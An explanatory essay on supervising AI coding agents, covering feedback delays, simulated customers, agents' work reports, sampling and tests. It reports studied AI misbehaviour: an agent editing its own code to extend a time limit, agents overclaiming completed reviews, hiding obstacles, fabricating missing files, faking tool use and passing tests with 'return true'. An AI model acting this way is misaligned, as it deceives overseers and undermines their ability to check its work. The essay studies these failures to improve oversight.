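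Such limits can leave work unfinished. The engineer's agent that stopped at 18:40 for lack of a password had run into one, and a whole night's output was lost. Somebody also has to think of the right limits in advance and put them where the agent can't change them. Passi and Singh recount that when the company Sakana AI tested a research agent in 2024, the agent tried to edit its own code to extend a time limit. Even a separate barrier can fail, as it did in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, which the company had intended to run without access to the open internet.

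#### Supervisors in shifts

Three supervisors in time zones eight hours apart could cover the whole day while each worked normal hours. This shortens the delay in catching any fault a person can recognise, including faults that no alarm covers. But it is expensive, because a week has 168 hours, and staffing one post around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness.

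Knowledge is also lost in a handover. A colleague in Sydney who takes over the engineer's agents didn't write the twenty job descriptions, and may not know that the sales team wants customers to see sold-out items. A smaller company could instead pay somebody to check the agents once at midnight, which would cut the longest gap between checks from 15 hours to nine. Whoever is on duty needs enough knowledge and authority to stop the work, or a night shift may make the same decision OpenAI's on-call staff made in June.

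#### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of its customers first and extends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. If the shop has 5,000 customers overnight and shows the agent's new checkout page to 1% of them, a fault reaches 50 people by morning instead of 5,000. Software can also automatically return to the previous version, which is called rollback, when failed payments rise above a set level, so nobody has to be awake.

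This slows every release, and the shop has to keep two versions working at once. A small group is also likely to miss rare faults. A fault that affects one customer in 500 has about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 50. Rollback restores the program but doesn't retrieve the e-mails the program has sent or repair the data it has changed.

An automatic rollback also reacts only to what the software measures. The new search that hides sold-out items works quickly and causes no errors, so the shop would keep extending it to more customers until some of them complained or bought less.

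## Waiting for customers: feedback that agents cannot speed up

The search that hides sold-out items could pass every check in the engineer's review, because it does what she asked for. She can learn from reviewing the code whether the agent built the search correctly, but not whether it was the right search to build, because that depends on what customers do with it.

More reviewers or better tests can shorten a review, but they can't make a customer who shops once a month come back sooner. That customer still has to need something, look for it, find it or give up, and later return or stay away. Anthropic gives a starker example from medicine, where greater intelligence can't reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades until people have taken it that long.

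### How long the answer takes

Companies often compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, in which software randomly shows some visitors the old version and others the new one. Suppose that 1.0% of the shop's visitors buy something, and the engineer wants to know whether a new product page raises this to 1.1%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of visitors she needs in each group:

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

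Here p is the present purchase rate and d is the difference she wants to detect. The 16 gives her an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. (It is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%.) For the product page:

n = 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² ≈ 158,000

The two groups together need about 317,000 visitors. If the shop has 10,000 a day, the test takes 32 days, however fast the agent wrote the page. If writing the page used to take ten days and now takes one night, the whole cycle shrinks from 42 days to about 33. By Amdahl's law, the time spent waiting for customers limits the gain.

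Because d is squared, large effects can be detected much sooner than small ones. A rise to 1.2% would take eight days to detect, and a rise to 1.05% about four months. A larger site, with ten million visitors a day, would have enough visitors within an hour, but it might still run the test for a week because people shop differently at weekends.

Other feedback takes just as long to collect at a large company as at a small one. Thirty-day retention is the share of customers who still use a product 30 days after they started, so measuring it takes at least 30 days. If agents ship 40 changes a day, 1,200 changes go live before the first result comes in. If retention has fallen, the cause could be any one of those changes, several of them together, or something outside the company. If the agents worked twice as fast, there would be 2,400 changes to consider.

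The company can separate the causes by giving each change its own switch and turning it on for a random half of the customers. All 1,200 tests can then run at once. But the old and new versions have to keep working together for a month, and the changes form about 719,000 pairs, any of which might interact. Even if none of the changes had any effect, about 60 would appear to, because each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Meanwhile, the agents keep building on changes that may turn out to be unwanted.

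### Deciding what to build

The AI researcher Andrew Ng calls this kind of limit the "Product Management Bottleneck", where product management means deciding what to build. In *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck*, Ng (2025) argues that coding agents speed up writing software once somebody has specified it, so deciding what to specify becomes the slow part, especially in early-stage projects. His slides for a Stanford course show a loop between building a prototype and getting feedback, with feedback marked as the new bottleneck. They also describe a trend towards fewer engineers per product manager, in some cases only one.

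Ng's remedy is to rely on product managers who understand users so well that their instinctive decisions are usually right. When his team was debating which of four features users would prefer, it surveyed about 1,000 users, and the results contradicted his own instinct. Ng would use such a survey to correct his understanding of users and then decide for himself, because surveys can be flawed and running one before every decision is slow.

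This is a sensible way to get more out of each survey, since one result can inform many later decisions. But if Ng had followed his instinct that time, his team would have quickly built the wrong feature, and he might not have found out for months. He gives no figures on how often such instincts are right. He accepts that intuition can't handle the huge number of decisions in areas such as online advertising, where software has to choose what to show on every page. The engineer's twenty jobs a night fall somewhere between that volume and the few large decisions Ng has in mind.

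Anthropic reports that its staff, working with AI, now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. It may be short of computing power or staff time rather than customers to ask. Either way, somebody has to choose among more options, often before anyone has evidence of which ones people want.

### More code, slightly more software, no more use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) has the best data on how much of the extra code reaches anybody. The study combines public records from the code-hosting site GitHub with Microsoft's internal data on who used its AI tools, covering more than 100,000 developers. It matches each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one who never visibly did. It then compares how the adopter's output changed in the months after adoption with how the other developer's output changed over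 the same months a year earlier, when hidden use of AI was less likely.

The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. After adopting all three, developers produced the following multiples of their earlier output:

| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
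| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits thus rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. The same comparison for two coding products without AI showed very small effects, which makes it less likely that the increases arose simply because developers adopt tools when they are about to be busy.

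Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor of A and the human effort stays the same, the later output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ is how strongly a stage depends on what it receives, and σ is how easily more of that material can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. With those values, twice as much code gives 43% more output at the next stage, and an unlimited amount gives only 59% more. The researchers call the model highly stylised. Agents also raised the number of pull requests by more than it predicts, probably because they help to produce pull requests directly and don't only supply the code for them.

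Review, integration and testing also come between a commit and a release, so the gap between commits and releases doesn't show that developers were waiting for customers. The gap may also be somewhat overstated, because the releases figure leaves out developers who had released nothing in the weeks before they adopted a tool, including any whom AI then helped to make their first release.

In the researchers' app store data, the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled. On Google's Android store, a long decline in new apps ended with a modest recovery. But customers' total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, stayed flat or fell in all three stores. The share of new iPhone apps that got fewer than ten ratings in that time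 rose from about 79% to 86%.

Many of the extra apps may not be very good, or they may be as good as earlier ones but people have limited time to find and try them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which from their data. They also note that use may be slow to respond, since developers have to learn from users over several versions, and the data include little more than a year of widespread agent use. If so, the flat figures partly reflect this delay.

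### Simulated customers

If real customers are slow to give feedback, a company could ask a language model to play them. The company gives the model a persona that describes a customer's age, habits and past purchases, then asks which version that customer would choose. It can do this a thousand times in an afternoon.

Two teams at Amazon have checked such simulations against real A/B tests. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) used 67 comparisons from past marketing tests. For each comparison, they created 1,000 simulated customers, each modelled on a real person who had taken part, and showed each customer both versions. The simulation correctly predicted whether the new version would do better or worse about 70% of the time.

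That is less impressive than it looks, because always predicting "better" would have been right 57% of the time and the simulation leaned towards that answer. The real tests were also so noisy that repeating one would have given the same direction only about 69% of the time, which makes it hard to show that a forecast is informative. On a score that takes account of confidence, the simulation got 0.70, worse than the 0.75 for answering "fifty-fifty" every time. Its verdicts on whether to launch, drop or leave a change undecided matched the real ones in 41% of cases, against 33% by chance. Hut and Masoero conclude that the uncorrected simulation isn't yet useful for launch decisions.

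The simulated customers also reacted far too strongly. In 16 of the comparisons, the researchers corrected for this with data on how real customers behaved before the test, which cut the squared error in the predicted size of effects by a factor of about 77. But a team choosing between two pages mainly needs to know which one works better.

Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, got better results, with 75% correct on tests of clicks and 80% on tests of subscriptions. But they had left out tests without a clear winner, which reduced more than 90 candidates to 40, and teams most need help with the close calls. Accuracy also depended on how the question was asked. When the simulated customers rated each version separately, they were right about clicks only 40% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The researchers chose the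 best format using the same 40 tests on which they reported its accuracy, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

Simulated customers can also underreact. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) applied a model to a public archive of tests by the website Upworthy and found that the model's raw answers recovered 39% of the effect on real people. Calibrating them against human answers closed the gap. A company can't assume that the error in its own simulation goes one way, so it still needs real customers to measure it. Persson adds that the problem is harder for long-term outcomes, and those are the ones a company most wants to stop waiting for.

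Longer exchanges with simulated customers add another problem. According to *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), two simulated users given the same persona but placed in different conditions can diverge until they are effectively different people. A difference in results between the conditions may then come from the users rather than the product. More detailed personas reduce this problem.

At most, this evidence supports using simulated customers for a first selection. Ng's slides recommend building 20 prototypes to see what works, and a simulation might help a team pick five of them to show to real people. But the team won't find out if the simulation screens out a good prototype, because no real customer will see it.

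### Support tickets and small releases

Agents can also read what real customers have written. An agent that reads every support ticket as it arrives could spot forty complaints about the same broken button long before a busy employee would. This shortens the time it takes to act on a complaint, but customers still take just as long to complain, and many leave without complaining at all. For example, a customer who searches for a sold-out kettle and sees no result may assume the shop never stocked it, so she has no reason to write to anyone.

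A small staged release limits the damage from a bad change, but it slows learning so much that it is nearly useless for finding small improvements. If the shop shows the new product page to 1% of its 10,000 daily visitors, 100 people see it each day. Because the other 99% form a very large comparison group, the engineer needs only about half as many people in the small group as an even split would require. Detecting a rise in purchases from 1.0% to 1.1% would still take roughly 80,000 people, or more than two years. A small release can catch serious faults much sooner. If the new page made buying impossible, three days without a sale would be fairly strong evidence, since that would happen only about 5% of the time with a working page.

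### When the answer comes in five minutes

Some work doesn't have to wait for customers. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve 630 lines of code that train a small language model. The agent's only measure of success was how well the trained model predicted text it hadn't seen. According to VentureBeat, the agent repeatedly proposed a change, edited the code, trained the model for about five minutes and checked the score. It kept the changes that improved the score and undid the others. In one night it ran 126 experiments and reduced the prediction error from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

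A longer run tried about 700 changes in two days, and around 20 of them helped. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the same 20 also made a larger model about 11% faster to train. That second check matters because a few of the 700 changes could have scored well by luck. Critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered automated tuning methods that laboratories had used for years. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, since his agent could write any code and learn from its earlier experiments. The criticism is about how new the method is and doesn't affect the speed of the feedback. If the 700 experiments had each needed the shop's 32-day test and had run one after another, they would have taken about 61 years.

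Anthropic's models have improved rapidly at a similar task, making training code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Their average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The company says its models are still much weaker at choosing goals.

Karpathy thinks agents can work on improving any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient substitute. In such areas, he says, researchers should remove themselves as the bottleneck. He is less optimistic about work without a clear measure, and told an interviewer that anything that "feels softer" goes worse, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*.

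Even in his experiment, Karpathy chose the score that defined "better" before he left, and researchers had good reason to trust it. The engineer could give her agents an equally quick measure, such as how many milliseconds a search takes. An agent could then try hundreds of versions overnight and keep every faster one, including the one that leaves out sold-out items.

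## Judging a result without following the steps

The engineer can check how long a search takes without reading any of her agents' code. Search time is described at an abstraction layer, a level of description that lets someone check a result without knowing how the worker produced it. Supervisors of large agent teams need such layers because the number of agents one person can supervise can't rise far while every hour of agent work requires a fixed amount of reading.

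Relying on an abstraction layer is safe when checking the result takes less work than redoing the task, the check covers everything that matters, and the worker can't pass it while failing at the task. Measuring search time meets only the first condition, because an agent can shorten it by leaving out products. Few checks fully meet all three, but one that covers most of what matters is still useful if the supervisor knows what it misses.

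### Accountants, product managers and compilers

A chief executive who couldn't prepare the company's accounts can still check them. She picks a few figures she understands, such as the rent or last month's sales to the largest customer, and compares them with the lease and the bank statement. This takes an hour, and it tests more than those few figures because the parts of the accounts have to agree with one another. A dishonest accountant would have to guess which figures she would pick, and would risk his career if he guessed wrong. This protection against faking is weaker with an agent, because it has no career to lose and can invent a matching set of supporting documents in seconds.

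A product manager can test a new checkout page in minutes, even if it took weeks to build, by placing an order and trying an expired card. Her test covers only what she can see. That used to be enough, because engineers had read the code and would have told her if the page stored card numbers insecurely. If agents wrote the page and nobody read the code, the same test is no longer enough, because nobody has checked the parts she can't see.

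A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Hardly any programmers read its output. They can work at the level of their own code because it specifies exactly what the program should do, and the compiler translates it by fixed rules. Millions of people also use the same compilers, so somebody else has usually run into a fault already. An agent starts from a paragraph of English, which specifies much less of what matters than code does and leaves many decisions open. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. Of the three comparisons, the compiler therefore seems the least like an agent.

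### Schluntz's rule for unread code

Erik Schluntz, who works on coding agents at Anthropic, uses all three comparisons in his 2025 talk *Vibe coding in prod*, and the compiler is his favourite. "Vibe coding" is Karpathy's name for letting a model write software while forgetting that the code exists, and "prod" means software in real use. Schluntz argues that once agents produce a day's or a week's work at a time, anyone who insists on reading every line will become the bottleneck. He says developers should "forget that the code exists, but not that the product exists", and find a level at which they can verify the product. A commentary on the talk, *From code writers to system designers and verifiers*, describes the resulting routine, in which a person defines the requirements, the AI writes the code, and the person verifies what it does.

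Schluntz's main example is a 22,000-line change to code that Anthropic uses for training models, which his team merged without reading all of it. People spent days working out the requirements and guiding the model. They kept most of the change in what Schluntz calls leaf nodes, parts of a program that no other part depends on, and they read the parts that others would build on. They designed the system so that a person could easily check its inputs and outputs, and ran long stress tests to check that it was stable. Schluntz says the team became as confident in this change as in any other, and saved about a week of human time.

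That is the team's judgement of its own work, and the case was fairly easy. The system ran offline, so security was hardly a concern, and the people checking it were experts. Schluntz himself doesn't think people without technical knowledge should build a business this way, because they wouldn't know which questions to ask.

In the online shop, the page that displays the refund report is a leaf node, unlike the payment library. The checkout page is harder to classify because all of the shop's income passes through it, even if no other code depends on it. Dependence shows how far a fault can spread through the code but not how much the code can harm customers, so the engineer would also have to check what any unread code can affect.

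Agents now write far more of the code at Anthropic than when Schluntz spoke. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that one tool people use through Slack lands 65% of that team's product engineering pull requests. The figure doesn't show how many of those pull requests a person read.

#### Costs that don't show

The main objection to judging code by its behaviour is that two programs can behave identically while one is much harder to change. If an agent copies the tax rate into forty places instead of storing it once, the shop works correctly until the rate changes. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that poor structure causes later. Schluntz concedes that there is no good way to measure it without reading the code, so he confines unread code to leaf nodes, where the debt affects nothing else.

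That works as long as they remain leaf nodes. If the refund report proves useful, an agent may build a stock forecast on top of it next month, and by then everyone may have forgotten that no person read the report's code. A company that follows Schluntz's rule therefore needs to record which parts are unread, and a person has to read each one before anything else uses it.

Somebody also has to repair the system when it breaks. A speaker named Kelly said at a 2025 conference, according to its organiser, AI Engineer, that changing who writes the code doesn't remove the need for a person who understands it well enough to investigate a failure. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues read every line for a similar reason. Coworkers decide how to connect other systems to the code, and they rely on its developer to know exactly how it works. Schluntz would probably reply that an agent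 can explain the code to anyone who asks, as he has it do with unfamiliar libraries, but this helps only if the explanation is right.

### What agents report about their own work

An agent's report on its work is the abstraction layer that takes the least effort to use. Because the agent writes the report, it is also the easiest check to pass while failing at the task. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the claims in 435 reports from real sessions on public software projects with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. At that rate, about six of the engineer's seventeen descriptions would contain a false or unsupported claim.

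The researchers also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing some real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and wrote "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the pull request was unchanged. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version. An agent can pass real tests and still report a false conclusion, so passed tests don't confirm a report. Users needed a median of three further messages to sort out such a case.

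These sessions come from developers who chose to publish their logs, and the rates may be different for companies' private code. The researchers will also have missed some faults in the reports, because they couldn't always tell from the records whether a claim was true.

Agents' reports of failure seem much more reliable than their reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, nine final reports that claimed completion conflicted with the records, while none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the engineer can probably believe the agent that called its job impossible, and should spend her time checking those that say they finished.

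#### Claiming to have read everything

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured false claims of completeness directly. The researchers asked agents running on twelve recent models to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs, and to state what they had covered. Every collection was small enough to fit in the model's context window. The researchers used records of each agent's tool use to determine which files it had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line found only in that file.

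Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete runs they claimed a full review, and in another 27% they didn't mention the gap. Depending on the model, agents misled the user in one of these ways in 59% to 96% of incomplete runs.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The tasks were deliberately long and tedious, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. The rates therefore can't be taken as averages for all agent work, though people most like to leave this kind of job running overnight.

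Agent teams did not solve the problem. In a further 1,200 runs on six of the models, the researchers either required or forbade the agent to hand parts of the review to other agents. Teams opened more of the files, but among the team runs that still missed some, the final report hid the gap in 83% to 100%, depending on the model. This may be because the lead agent doesn't check what it passes on. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

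#### Hiding a failure

An agent can also meet an obstacle that makes the job impossible. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents 200 tasks with an ordinary obstacle of this kind, and checked whether the final answer mentioned it. The averages for eleven models were:

| Obstacle | Runs in which the agent hid it |
|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 63% |
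| The file didn't contain the information needed | 76% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | 54% (used the other file without saying so) |
| There was no tool for downloading the file | 72% |
| The file didn't exist online | 61% |

When the file didn't exist, agents made one up and saved it under the requested name in 45% of runs, without any hint that it was invented. A supervisor who checked only that the file was there would have missed the fabrication.

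"Deceivers" is a strong word, because the study counts any run whose report makes the work look more successful than it was, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. The models are also more than a year old, and one of them, GPT-5, never hid that a file didn't exist online. Guo and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's training against deception, but GPT-5 still hid the missing download tool in 73% of runs. The problem is not clearly solved in newer models either. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

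Both groups suspect that training rewards answers that look complete, because a person or program that scores only the final answer can't tell claimed success from real success. Neither study tests this explanation.

Instructions help to some extent. When Guo and colleagues told three of the models not to guess and to report any problem, hidden failures fell from 64–83% of runs to 25–50%. Dropping the requirement for a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list, also reduced hidden failures considerably. Any form that agents fill in should therefore include a place to say that the job couldn't be done.

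Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should give, for each claim, the version it concerns, the evidence for it and what remains unchecked. In one case, an agent tested a plug-in outside the full program for 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plug-in then hung. An honest report would have said that the plug-in started when run alone and that nobody had yet tried it in the full program. Nobody has tested whether such reports help supervisors make better decisions.

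### Traces

A trace is the full log of a run. It contains the model's own writing, such as its reasons for each step, and the scaffold's record of tool use. Like a report, the model's writing can be wrong about why the agent acted. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study estimated that an agent gave the wrong reason for its actions 10% of the time, and was just as confident when it did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which models' stated reasoning didn't reflect what had driven their actions.

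The scaffold's record is better evidence because the agent normally doesn't write it. The engineer could have a simple program list the files each agent opened, as Smyth and colleagues did, and compare the list with the report. This takes almost no effort and would expose an agent that claimed to have read a file it never opened, but it can't show whether the agent understood a file it did open. Agents have also interfered with such records. Smyth and colleagues recount METR's finding that, in the Hugging Face incident, at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool use.

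### Do better summaries help people find errors?

People can't read the whole trace of a long run, so designers have tried to present traces better. After their experiment on pizza orders and aquarium tickets, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran two more, again with twelve people each. In these, the agent had already finished, and participants had to decide whether its answer to a question was right.

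One experiment compared three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text cited the evidence for the answer, and a specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. They also took longer with the specification, nearly nine minutes per task compared with about six and a half for the others. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

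People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart may have done worst because it showed a sensible sequence of steps but not how well the agent had carried them out.

For the last experiment, the researchers built a display around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant place in the trace. Each participant judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong:

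| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants accepting two more right answers with the new display. So the new display helped people check faster but didn't help them catch more errors, and it made them more confident when they were wrong.

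With twelve participants, all of these differences are uncertain, and the difference in speed could easily be due to chance. Participants could also search the web and do the task themselves, which may have narrowed the gap between the displays. A plausible reason for the misplaced confidence is that the display, though easier to read than the trace, was still largely the agent's report. The researchers wrote the marks by hand, following the agent's own account, so if the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick.

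Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

### Checking a sample

The chief executive who picks a few figures is taking a sample. If she picks at random, she can calculate how much a clean result is worth. Suppose that a share p of all items contains a fault. The chance that one randomly chosen item is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one fault, she needs to bring that down to 5%, which gives:

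n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For small p, the answer is close to 3 divided by p. If the engineer spends 24 minutes on each item, as on her agents' overnight work, the sample takes her this long:

| Items with a fault | Items to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 12 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 120 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,200 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 12,000 hours, or six working years |

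Sampling can therefore reveal frequent carelessness, but it is a poor way to show that agents are hardly ever dangerous. If the engineer reads 299 items and finds no faults, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a hundred are faulty. Among 10,000 items, there could still be nearly a hundred faults, and she wouldn't know where they were.

She also has to recognise a fault when she reads it. If she notices only half the faults, close to the rate in the last experiment, she needs to read 598 items instead of 299. Sampling saves almost no reading in a small batch. If one of her seventeen pull requests is bad and she reads five at random, she has a 29% chance of picking it, and to reach 95% she would have to read all seventeen.

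#### When faults cluster

The formula assumes that she draws each item at random from all the work she wants to judge. Suppose the agents deliver 100 items a night for 100 nights, and 100 of the 10,000 items are faulty. If she draws 299 items at random from the whole period, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty item, even if all the faulty items come from one night. But people often sample whole batches because it is easier. If she reads all 300 items from three randomly chosen nights, she has only a 3% chance of including the bad one.

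A random sample describes only the period it came from, so a supervisor would have to sample every night and read more after any change to the model or the instructions.

#### When faults lie where nobody looks

A supervisor who checks a sample of the work can find only the faults that are visible in the parts they read. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, agents reported a planted defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines that revealed it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. The reviewers in that study were AI agents, but human supervisors also can't find faults in files they haven't opened.

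The engineer can improve her odds of finding faults by choosing the sample after the agents have finished, so they can't take more care over the items she will read. She can also read every change that touches payments, where a fault would do the most harm, and sample the rest. To find harmful actions that don't show up in the code, such as renting a server, she would have to sample the logs. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, she would need to read about 30,000 to have a good chance of finding one. That is more than her twenty agents would take in three nights at 30 consequential actions an hour each.

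## Tests, specifications and proofs

The engineer wouldn't need to sample if a program could check all 30,000 items for her. She would first have to write down what makes an item acceptable, precisely enough for the program to apply. The methods range from a few worked examples to a mathematical proof. The stronger ones cover more cases but take more work beforehand, and all of them leave something for a person to read.

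### Example tests

Most automated tests are examples. Somebody picks an input and writes down the correct output, and a computer compares it with what the program produces. For the shop's delivery charges, a test might check that sending a 2 kg parcel to France costs €9. If the test passes, the program calculates the correct charge for that parcel, but it could still get a 3 kg parcel wrong. A program that always returns €9 would also pass.

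Agents do find such shortcuts. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how agents at the security company StrongDM could pass narrow tests with the code "return true", which gives the answer "true" for every input. A supervisor who relies on example tests therefore has to read them and know who wrote them and whether an agent changed any overnight. Reading the tests usually takes less time than reading the program, though a thorough set can be longer than the program.

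Tests can also cover the whole request but miss a requirement that everyone took for granted. *SWE-Gate* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes an example from Pydantic, a software library. A developer proposed a way to leave certain extra fields out of the library's output. One test can check that the fields are gone, but a separate test has to check that programs written for the old format still work. The need to keep those programs working came up only in code review.

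### How often passing the tests is enough

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from public projects. An agent gets a problem's description and the code before it was fixed, and its change counts as correct if it passes tests the agent hasn't seen. METR had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing changes, after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions.

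At that rate, eight or nine of the engineer's seventeen pull requests would need more work despite passing their tests. Her rate could be lower, because METR used agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 and didn't let them revise their work in response to comments. It could also be higher, because METR's agents couldn't see or change the tests, while hers may have written their own.

Developers seem to know that passing tests isn't enough. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), they rated how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed every automated check. For refactors, which restructure code without altering what it does, 146 people rated an AI-written change lower than a human-written one and 21 rated it higher. Some of this may be general distrust of AI, but tests also can't show whether the new structure is any better.

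Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description. Three experts had vetted every problem when OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, so even careful people miss faults in a specification.

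OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review counted 200 of the set's 731 tasks as broken, and human reviewers counted 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

A test that wrongly accepts work is more dangerous for a supervisor than one that wrongly rejects it, which mostly wastes time, because nobody has a reason to look again at work that passed. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, wrongly accepting work was the fault human reviewers chose most often in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. The earlier audit provides little evidence about this fault because it covered only problems that the model tended to fail. Companies' own tests may well be worse, since few companies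 have several engineers examine each one.

Some models also passed SWE-bench Pro by copying solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Hiding a test does little to show that an agent can solve the problem if the agent can find the solution elsewhere.

### Scenarios hidden from the agents

StrongDM responded to its agents' shortcuts by hiding the checks from them. Its three-person AI team, which started in July 2025, doesn't allow people to write or review code. Instead of ordinary tests, the team writes scenarios, each describing a user's task from start to finish. It often keeps them outside the code base, where the agents that write the program can't read or change them. A language model then judges whether each run would probably have satisfied the user, and the team tracks the share that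 would, which it calls "satisfaction".

The software manages people's permissions in services such as Slack and Google Drive. Those services limit how often a program can call them, so the team had agents build imitations of six of them. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations. If the agents misunderstood a service in the same way when they built the product and the imitation, the product could pass every scenario and still fail on the real service. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the team reduced this risk by requiring the imitations to work with popular client libraries, the ready-made code that programs use to call the real services.

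At StrongDM, people no longer read code, but somebody still has to judge whether the scenarios cover what matters. For permissions, the scenarios need to cover everyone who should be refused access. A satisfaction score of 99% might be excellent for a search page, but not for a permissions system if the other 1% of runs let former employees into the company's files. McCarthy publishes no scores or fault rates, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works. Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, was impressed, though he called security software the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed code. The cost also put him off. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month.

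Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects on legal grounds that such rules invert how people assign responsibility for what software does. If nobody wrote or read the faulty line, the people who chose the scenarios are the closest to the fault. Other organisations have the opposite rule. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from OWASP, a security organisation, and Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, require a person to review every pull request.

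### Rules on the structure of code

A linter is a program that reads code without running it and rejects forbidden patterns. The engineer could use one to ensure that only the shop's payment module contacts the payment provider. To find out what the shop can send to the provider, she would then only have to read that module, not the whole code base. The linter doesn't ensure that the module itself is correct.

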